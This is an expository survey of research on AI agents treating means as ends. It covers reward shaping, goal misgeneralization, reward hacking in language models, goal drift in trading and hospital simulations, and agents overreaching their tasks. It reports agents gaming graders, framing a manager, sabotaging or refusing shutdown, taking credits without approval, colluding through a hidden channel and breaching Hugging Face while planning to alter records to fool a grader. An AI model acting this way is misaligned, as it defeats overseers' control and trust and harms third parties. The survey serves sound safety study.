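Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference, because the agent would still rank its policies the same way. With β at about 10%, the scores are:

| State | Reward | Value relative to the common state | Training score |
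|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 18.6 | +1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

The seemingly harmless +1 leads the agent to stay on the stepping stone, even though the terminal goal still has by far the highest score. An agent that stays now collects 1 a step, while one that completes the cycle collects about 21 in 102 steps, or 0.21 a step. The true return from staying is −1 a step.

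The failure sets in abruptly. At 5% mixing, the stepping stone still scores slightly below zero, and the agent completes the cycle as it should. At a little over 6%, it stops on the stepping stone permanently. With a reward of 200 for the terminal goal, about 1.5% is enough, because a larger reward also raises the value of the stepping stone.

Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the agent gets the worst possible return once the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They expect similar failures in other environments where the agent cannot often revisit the states with high rewards, but can often occupy states that have high value and rewards well below the average.

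The first condition matters as much as the faulty score. With the scores in the table, an agent that could leave the common state more than about one time in nineteen would complete the cycle. Power could easily meet both conditions, because an agent can hold it at every step but can finish most tasks only once, and holding it may benefit no one.

Like the planners with fixed goals, this agent never changes its own goal. The goal changed when people handed it to the agent. Their goal was displaced, but no agent turned its own means into an end. In this respect the model resembles intrinsification less than it resembles a change of members, in which a newcomer takes over the work and wants something slightly different.

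### Why people's choices mix reward and value

Designers sometimes reward a means on purpose, to speed up learning. An agent can also come to treat a means as an end without anyone intending it. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

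A common training method has the same weakness. People compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm finds the reward function that best explains their choices. The method relies on the assumption that people judge only what happens in the clips, but they also consider what each clip is likely to lead to. They will probably prefer a clip in which the agent reaches the stepping stone to one in which it waits in the common state.

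Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing can reach 100% when people compare single moves from the same starting point and judge the future correctly. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the algorithm learns the value and treats it as the reward. The stepping stone then scores 18.6. In the three-state example, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving the common state, this produces the worst possible return whenever the terminal goal's reward exceeds about 1.01, which is barely enough to make reaching it worthwhile. Longer clips lead to partial mixing.

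In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used learned reward functions to train agents to play Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The same mistake could make an agent resist shutdown. If people want an agent to switch itself off, and the learned reward function rewards it for steps toward shutting down, the agent may stay on to keep collecting those rewards. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, this agent would avoid shutdown because people had tried to teach it to shut down.

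These results cover one small example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. In the model, no one notices the failure and steps in. They imagine an AI therapist that keeps patients with obsessive compulsive disorder practising very short abstentions from their compulsions, because it earns nothing from a patient it has cured. They accept that a well-meaning provider would fix this, but worry that the therapist would then settle on another intermediate goal.

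### Potential-based reward shaping

Rewarding progress does not have to create a trap. Engineers call the practice of adding such rewards reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to do it. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is:

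γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the stepping stone has a potential of 2, every other state has a potential of 0, and the discount rate γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The agent gains 2 when it reaches the stepping stone, gains nothing extra for staying, and loses 2 when it leaves. The reward for staying is still −1 a step, so the agent moves on.

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of extra reward never changes which policies are best, and that any other kind might, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why an agent can't increase its total bonus by moving in loops. Single moves around a loop may earn a positive bonus, but the discounted bonuses from a given starting state add up to the same total for every policy.

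The remedy requires a designer who can tell the means from the end. A reward function learned from human choices mixes the value into one set of numbers, and a designer must separate it out before converting it into a potential. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that exact potential-based shaping is "rarely tractable" in complex environments where the true potentials are unknown, so practical methods give up the guarantee to make learning easier. The guarantee holds for any potential, but a badly chosen one gives the agent little useful guidance, so designers have little reason to use it.

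Some current systems lack the guarantee. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), the guarantee does not cover Text2Reward and Eureka, which use language models to produce more general rewards, and bad output from those models can change which policy is best. *Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, deliberately drops the guarantee because its designers want partial progress to count. Its weaker safeguard is that any attempt that passes the final check scores higher than any attempt that fails.

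### Hoarding keys with a correct reward

Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a maze with keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well.

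The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already owned, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to showing a means becoming an end, since the keys had only ever been useful for opening chests. But the agent may have learned to value keys for themselves from the start, because they were a more frequent sign of success than open chests and training rarely penalized this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that in a similar maze with three keys and ten chests, an agent that values keys for themselves still ends up opening chests. Showing intrinsification would require evidence that an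 earlier version of the same agent left useless keys alone.

More varied training can help. In the coin game from the same study, the agent followed the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places.

### Language models rewarded for each step

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reproduced something close to the stepping-stone failure in a small language model trained on mathematics problems. The model earned 5 points for a correct answer, plus up to 1 point for each reasoning step, based on a second model's assessment of whether the step was correct. Six well-scored steps could therefore earn more than a correct answer.

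The model learned to write many short, empty steps, some of them only a word or an emoji. After one pass through the training data, it solved 11% of the test problems, down from 25% before training. The same model reached 31% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding the difference between neighbouring steps' scores also brought it to 31%. Under that rule the step scores cancel out, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so adding empty steps doesn't increase the total reward.

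*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure, in which a model wrote down its preliminary thinking but never solved the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for its critiques repeated the same ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

In these experiments, people rewarded a means and the AI pursued it at the expense of the end, as Marklund and colleagues' model predicts. But the agent in their model actually achieves the means, whereas the AI here produced emoji, which are not steps in a proof. The scoring also measured the means poorly, which explains part of the failure.

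### When a rewarded shortcut changes wider behaviour

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on coding tasks where this was possible, for example by ending a program before any test could run. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results as showing that models that learned to cheat went on to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct.

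Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In one of their tests, the model works as a trading assistant and can fabricate a violation by a human manager, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Across all their tests, models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that had not, and permission to cheat removed most of the difference.

Other results are less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got several openly available models to cheat reliably, but the wider misconduct varied a lot. One small model framed the manager in 65% of trials, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed very little. Giving models permission to cheat had no clear benefit. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained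 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Larger models exploited those users less in the role of a life coach, but more in the role of a general assistant.

These results show that training on a rewarded shortcut can change a model's behaviour far beyond the original task, but they are weak evidence of a means becoming an end. Framing a manager does not help anyone pass a coding test, so a model that had come to value passing tests for its own sake would have no reason to do it. Permission also changed the model's behaviour even though the scoring rule stayed the same, which suggests another cause.

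Jose and Stastny think that models already associate cheating with misalignment, and that learning to cheat therefore makes them more misaligned. They tried to break this link by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat it behaved even worse than models that had not seen the documents, so a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect its behaviour.

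A better candidate for a new end is the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared their behavior. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise to its supervisor 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat also raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

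*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a measure of how far a model has internalised a flawed reward began to rise about 45 training steps before misconduct on unrelated questions did. That order is consistent with a new goal forming before the misconduct, but it does not prove that one causes the other.

Højmark and colleagues point out that their method cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else, such as avoiding modification. If approval were only a means, the model would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect its goals. Researchers could test this by removing the grader's influence, and could repeat the test on versions saved throughout training. If early versions stopped seeking approval once it was useless and later versions kept seeking it, that would be good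 evidence that a means had become an end.

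## Language-model agents given a temporary goal

Several research groups have told a language-model agent to pursue a means for a while, then watched whether it returned to its real goal. That goal comes from the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and the model reads before any message from a user. At each step, the model reads the system prompt again, along with a record of everything that has happened since, including its own earlier messages, and produces its next action. The model's internal settings stay fixed. Time spent on the means can therefore affect the agent's later behaviour only through the record and through whatever the agent has changed in its surroundings.

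Researchers speak of goal drift when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal as its work goes on.

### The trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a portfolio at an imaginary hedge fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But it first had to maximise returns, ignoring emissions, until the fund managed $5 billion. The stated reason was that a fund of this size could take part in large environmental investments, so profit was explicitly a means. Once the fund passed the threshold, the agent was supposed to sell the high-emission shares it had accumulated and put all its money into low-emission companies.

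Each step represented one quarter of trading. The agent had to look up the fund's size because nobody would tell it when the first phase ended. The researchers fixed the end of that phase in advance, regardless of what the agent did, so they could vary its length from 2 quarters to 64. They scored the agent's behaviour over the next ten quarters. The agent could not serve both goals with the same purchase. In one typical quarter, for example, analysts forecast growth of less than 2% for the clean companies and 8 to 11% for the polluters.

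In some runs the agent also came under pressure after the threshold. Pension funds sent emails complaining about poor returns, and news articles described rivals that had done better after dropping their environmental rules. None of these messages contained an instruction to change the agent's goal.

Arike and colleagues measured drift with two scores, both relative to an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. The score for new purchases is based on the share of available money invested in clean companies. If the comparison agent invested 80% of its money this way and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. Leaving money unspent also raises the score. The score for old holdings is based on the share of polluters in the final portfolio. If polluters still make up 50% of the tested agent's shares and 5% of the comparison agent's, the score is 0.45. On both scales, 0 means no drift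 and 1 is the maximum.

The four models tested date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Longer first phases generally led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the four. It made no misaligned purchases in 240 runs, some of which had a first phase of 64 quarters, but it left a few old shares unsold under the hardest conditions.

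Failing to sell was more common than buying the wrong shares. When there was no pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares, but the longer its first phase had lasted, the more of its old holdings it kept. An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake should have kept buying profitable shares, so this pattern looks more like neglect.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered correctly. In runs without pressure, models that answered wrongly nearly always described a mixture of low emissions and profit, and only GPT-4o mini ever named profit alone. In one run, the question prompted GPT-4o to notice that it still held shares in two heavy polluters. It stated its goal correctly and recommended selling them immediately.

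Arike and colleagues presented the experiment as a way to study early signs of intrinsification, in which a means becomes an end. The experiment tests displacement better than entrenchment because, although money is a form of power, no agent had to give any up. An agent that sold its shares in polluting companies and bought shares in clean ones would have managed about as much money as one that kept them.

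### Why the agents drifted

Distance from the system prompt could not by itself explain the drift. In the longer runs, the prompt was tens of thousands of words back by the end of the first phase, so the model might have been giving it less weight. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless fragment. Drift was much lower in nearly every case.

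The drift may also have come from imitation. A language model tends to continue patterns in the preceding text, which after a long first phase contains many examples of the agent chasing profit. To test this, the researchers kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment were generally the most affected.

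This supports imitation as the explanation, but the scoring makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that copied nonsense could not use its trading tools, and it would receive the maximum drift score without ever having pursued profit. The test shows that a model can keep repeating its earlier behaviour, whatever that behaviour was.

The researchers also had models continue from each other's records of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, possibly because that record contained more reminders of the real goal. Sonnet made misaligned purchases for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record.

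Finally, they deleted the record at the end of the first phase but left the portfolio and the system prompt in place. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the first phase, so the portfolio's size and complexity did not explain the earlier rise. But this test can't fully separate imitation from a change of goal. Because the model's settings were fixed, an agent could have kept a new goal only in the record, and deleting the record would have removed that goal too.

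The statistical evidence for these results is weak. To check the imitation explanation, Arike and colleagues correlated each model's drift in the nonsense test with its drift in the original experiment, using five lengths of the first phase. Most of the correlations were high, between about 0.7 and 0.9, but with only five points a correlation must reach roughly 0.88 to be statistically significant, and most did not. Most of the differences in the exchange of records were not significant either. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for imitation "only suggestive".

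Each model had twenty runs at each length, but all twenty started from the same recorded first phase, so they are weaker evidence than twenty independent runs would be. If that recording was unusual, it would have affected every run.

Independent work on other tasks makes imitation more plausible. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next. As the conversation grew, their models gave more weight to their own earlier replies and less to the system prompt, while the weight on the user's messages stayed about the same. The models also seemed to align each new reply with earlier ones, word by word.

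Deleting most of the record every few steps raised the average score across eight tasks from 54 to 69 for the small model Qwen3-8B, and from 65 to 71 for GPT-4o mini. As in the trading experiments, the models were small or old.

### Newer models and inherited records

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiments with GPT-4o mini and seven newer model variants: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A thinking version writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each trading experiment normally had ten runs per model.

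They reversed the two goals, making profit the real goal and low emissions the temporary one. They also used a single score for the whole portfolio, which can return to zero if the agent corrects its mistakes.

When put under pressure without a temporary goal, all the newer models kept pursuing profit for 30 quarters, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had given in to the pressure, and let them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini kept drifting. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

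The temporary goal was harder for the models. After 32 quarters of cutting emissions, most of the newer models recognised that it was time to switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude still drifted noticeably. In the inherited version, GPT-4o mini ran the 32 quarters and ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters of taking over.

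Most of the others correctly spent each new budget on profitable companies but kept the environmental shares they had inherited. The prompt told them to use their entire budget, including earlier investments, as the current phase required. Qwen3-235B made the same mistake in a run where the record was of its own actions. It described two slow-growing companies as "prime candidates for sale", then kept the shares because it had "no explicit sell orders".

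Agents held on to polluting companies in the 2025 experiments and to clean companies in these. The models differed, so the comparison is loose, but a tendency to keep whatever they already held fits both results better than a preference for profit or for the environment.

The inherited runs provide stronger evidence for inertia. The newer models had not spent a single quarter on the temporary goal, so they could not have come to value it by pursuing it. They continued it because it was in the record. However, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that recent models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote the earlier messages attributed to them. Models that notice this may behave differently from an agent continuing its own work.

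Menon and colleagues therefore also tested models on records of their own earlier actions. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The thinking Claude usually did too, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite" of its mandate. Some models thus stayed with the old goal even though neither goal was a means to the other.

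Part of the apparent drift was probably confusion about the instructions. After inheriting GPT-4o mini's record, GPT-5 mini followed its goal imperfectly. It followed the goal consistently once the researchers added a sentence clarifying that the budget included money already invested. The same sentence made little difference to most other models.

The researchers also could not predict drift from how well a model generally obeyed its system prompt. Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to drift, but when a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, it followed the prompt more often than the Gemini models did.

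### The emergency room

Menon and colleagues built a second simulation to see whether their findings held outside finance. The agent managed the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its real goal was to put insured patients first, and its temporary goal was to put the most urgent cases first until a set time. Pressure came from news reports, legal warnings and patient deaths. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. They ran each experiment five times per model.

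Most newer models also resisted the pressure here, though less consistently, and the standard Gemini and the thinking Claude drifted. Inherited records did less damage than in the trading simulation. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after a temporary goal, all except Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini recovered completely.

Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Another reason may be that patients leave the queue when a doctor sees them, so the effects of old decisions gradually disappear, whereas shares stay in a portfolio until somebody sells them. If so, inertia does the most harm where an agent has built up something that lasts.

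### Longer tasks and current models

More recent agents can work much longer without losing track of their task. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built video games from scratch, averaging around a thousand model calls per run. A second model reviewed steps sampled from throughout each run and judged that 96 to 100% of those by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 still served the task.

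On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its original plan in about 9% of the sampled steps in the last quarter of the run, but all of those steps still served the goal. Bostrom expected a rational agent to treat its subgoals this way. However, the agents in Bai and colleagues' study had no temporary goal to abandon, so we can't tell from their record whether current models would abandon one.

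Smaller failures of this kind still occur. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that found the actress it needed in its first search, then ran three more searches about the same film. In a team of agents, one assigned to check answers kept rejecting good ones, much as Merton's officials applied rules that had stopped serving their purpose. A separate model, trained to step in when an agent went off course, raised scores by an average of 6.7 points across seven sets of questions, with less than one intervention per task. Agents that respond so readily to correction have probably not acquired a goal that competes with their original one.

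Researchers have no agreed way to measure any of this, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). The review also notes that agents can have a high overall success rate but recover slowly when their objective changes mid-conversation.

Few experiments have tested whether an agent is drawn to the means itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In it, OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid to reach a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its moves off the best route were towards the key. On another grid, which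 had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67% of the time.

The language-model agent's pursuit of the key resembles the key-hoarding in Langosco and colleagues' maze, but it is no stronger evidence that a means became an end. The language-model agent had not used a key earlier in those runs. It may have gone for this one because keys usually matter in games and the instructions explained what the key was for.

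### Goals from prompts and goals from training

In the trading and emergency-room experiments, the real goal came from a few paragraphs of text, and such a goal may be shallower than one a model acquires in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this difference in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave programming agents a system-prompt rule that favoured one value over another, then put arguments against the rule in code comments.

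GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check to save time, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it was carrying out the check in every run. When it was told to carry out the check and the comments argued for speed, it mostly followed the instruction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both drifted mainly towards security and privacy, which they had probably learned to favour in training. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, drifting away from privacy under pressure.

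This makes it risky to apply the trading results to goals from training, which may be considerably harder to displace. It also suggests that when a model seems to lose a goal, it may be returning to an older one. If training had given a model a strong tendency to seek power, the effect of a prompt telling it to give up power might wear off. The trading experiments were not designed to detect this, and neither were Saebo and colleagues' tests, which covered only values such as privacy, speed and convenience.

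### Inheriting a security police

A model that takes over another's record is in some ways like a new government that inherits its predecessor's security police. The government may sincerely want something different and spend its new revenue on schools, for example, but the police already have offices, files and a budget, and they will continue unless somebody decides to close them. The Cheka, for instance, reused tsarist police methods and staff. Qwen3-235B similarly kept its old shares, waiting for an order to sell.

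The comparison explains how an instrument of power can outlast its purpose even when no one values it for its own sake. It fits later events in Russia less well, because party leaders there kept finding new uses for the police. In the trading simulation, there is no evidence that the agents kept their old shares because they had found a new use for them.

A portfolio is also much easier to get rid of than a police force. Police officers may lose their income or face trial for what they did under the old government, so they have reason to resist, and they have weapons and secret files to do it with.

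## AI agents that took more access than their task needed

The researchers gave the trading agents their portfolio, so those agents never had to take anything. Passwords, computing time and control over a machine are closer to the power that revolutionaries seize. In 2026 two research groups measured how often AI agents take more of these than a task needs, and in July that year agents that OpenAI was testing took far more from another company. In each case, there is much better evidence on whether the agents gained power beyond their task than on whether they kept it or wanted it for anything except the task.

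### How often agents overreach

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each agent worked through ten tasks in a row on the same machine, with up to 25 turns per task. The study counted an action as power-seeking only if it went beyond what the task required. For example, it would count if an agent told to create an account that can only read log files also gave itself unrestricted control of the machine. The study looked for self-preservation, greater autonomy, extra resources, unauthorised changes to the machine and concealment.

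Some agents read a warning that the operator would terminate them if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Others read a warning that reviewers would check their work for cheating, and the rest read both or neither. Each model had ten runs in each condition, and the agents attempted 2,800 tasks in total.

A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of these tasks, or 1.8%. It tended to be too strict, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the flags. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost half of the original flags were for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Azarm and colleagues think that some of its apparent overreach was confusion. Its instructions included the names of later tasks, and after finishing one task it would start the next unprompted, guessing what the operator wanted. The true rate could also be higher than the corrected one, because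 the reviewers read only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed.

The threat of termination did not make overreach more common. The judge flagged 1% of tasks when agents read only that threat and 2% when they read neither warning, a difference of seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat. When its pass rate was 69%, it went back to repair tasks it had failed and said it wanted to get above 70%. It was acting to preserve itself, but in a way the operator had more or less asked for.

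Task difficulty mattered more. The judge flagged overreach in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, the model with no overreach, usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns.

### When a shortcut is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more directly whether agents take extra power because it helps. It uses seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of money for cloud computing. The agent can reduce the team's usage and ask for an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include using an account with higher privileges and disabling the controls that are about to shut down a machine.

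The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, changing one feature at a time. Ten models attempted each combination three times, which made 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The counts for each condition follow from the differences that the paper reports:

| Condition | Runs in which agents took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 4 |
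| Someone is watching | 6 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with added existential framing | 3 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 |
| The rules forbid the shortcut, but the official procedure is blocked | 37 |

The two conditions with permission are the most informative, because they show whether agents still take a shortcut when it doesn't help them. Agents that were free to take the shortcut did so 17 times when it helped and only once when it did not. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had little reason to hold back when the shortcut did not help. This comparison is better evidence than the grid experiment in which an agent picked up a useless key, because only the usefulness of the shortcut changed between the two conditions. But not every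 shortcut was a form of power, and one of the most frequent was overriding a maintenance pause.

Agents took the shortcut most often when they could not finish the task honestly. They had usually tried the official procedure first. When the budget procedure was blocked, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Stressing to agents how much depended on success made almost no difference.

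Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding agents of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

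Neither study measured whether agents keep what they take. In *Instrumental Choices*, the run ended when the task did, so nobody could see whether GLM-5.1 would have returned the credits once the official budget was restored.

### The dispute over shutdown

An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps the power it has, so shutdown tests come closer to measuring entrenchment. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation.

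Rajamanoharan and Nanda answered that the instructions were unclear. The models had been asked to complete a list of problems and to allow the shutdown, but not told which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, the ones they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues later reported that some models interfered despite explicit instructions, although the wording had a large effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the exchange and concluded that ambiguity and sensitivity to the prompt can explain much of the behaviour.

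If a clearer instruction ends the model's resistance to shutdown, the model was not resisting just to keep running. It may have stayed on as a means to finish the problems, or it may have misread what its user wanted. Cases where the resistance continues are harder to interpret, since a model can also fail to follow a clear instruction for reasons unrelated to survival.

*SysAdmin* has the same difficulty. During some tasks, the researchers sent the agent a security alert telling it to abandon its work and leave the machine. The alert contained a code that the agent's initial instructions had listed as genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 still refused 60 to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude argued that a real order would not arrive as a user's message, and that an attacker could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 asked for a cryptographically signed message, though there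 was no system for signing messages.

These are reasonable worries for an administrator who fears intruders, and Azarm and colleagues scored the refusals separately from power-seeking. But Grok 4 dismissed the alert as an attempt to trick it into breaking its safety rules twice as often when its instructions also contained the threat of termination, which suggests that more than those worries was involved. A better test would send the order through a channel that the agent already accepts as genuine. The researchers could not do this with Claude because they had no way to send it a system message mid-conversation.

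An operator who needs to stop an agent faces the same problem whatever the agent's reasons for refusing. Even an agent with no interest in its own survival can become entrenched if it refuses to stop because of a mistaken suspicion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research.

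About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They gained control of parts of its production systems and copied private data and code before the company shut them out on 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

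The problem began with tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. This fits the two benchmarks, in which agents overreached mostly when they were stuck. It also suggests that the agents did not seek access for its own sake, since agents with solvable tasks could have used it too. But those agents had less time to find the message board, because an agent stops running once it solves its task.

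Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without using the assigned flaw. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader, such as altering their own records. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the grader worked.

According to METR, however, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their answers at the start and received full marks. Instead, they kept acquiring access to deal with a danger they had overestimated, much as the rational planner keeps building defences because it expects to be safe soon.

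### What the agents wanted

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Some had several motives:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
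| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or earlier records. OpenAI's own technical report emphasizes the second motive more and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. On either account, the agents wanted access for a narrow purpose connected with their test.

The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials come closest to seeking power in general. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and one reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. The access was still a means, but only very loosely connected to the original task. The numbers are uncertain because AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, sorted the motives, and METR did not have time to check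 their work in detail.

Some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. One that still had a large budget for further work considered ending its run early so that the others could learn about the grader. It judged its own prospects already poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that wanted power for itself would be unlikely to do this. The behavior does look like displacement of the assigned goal, since these agents stopped trying to solve their own tasks. But the model's training had rewarded collaboration, so they may have been following an older habit, as some programming agents did when their instructions conflicted with values from training.

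The agents generally knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few agents ruled out some actions. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

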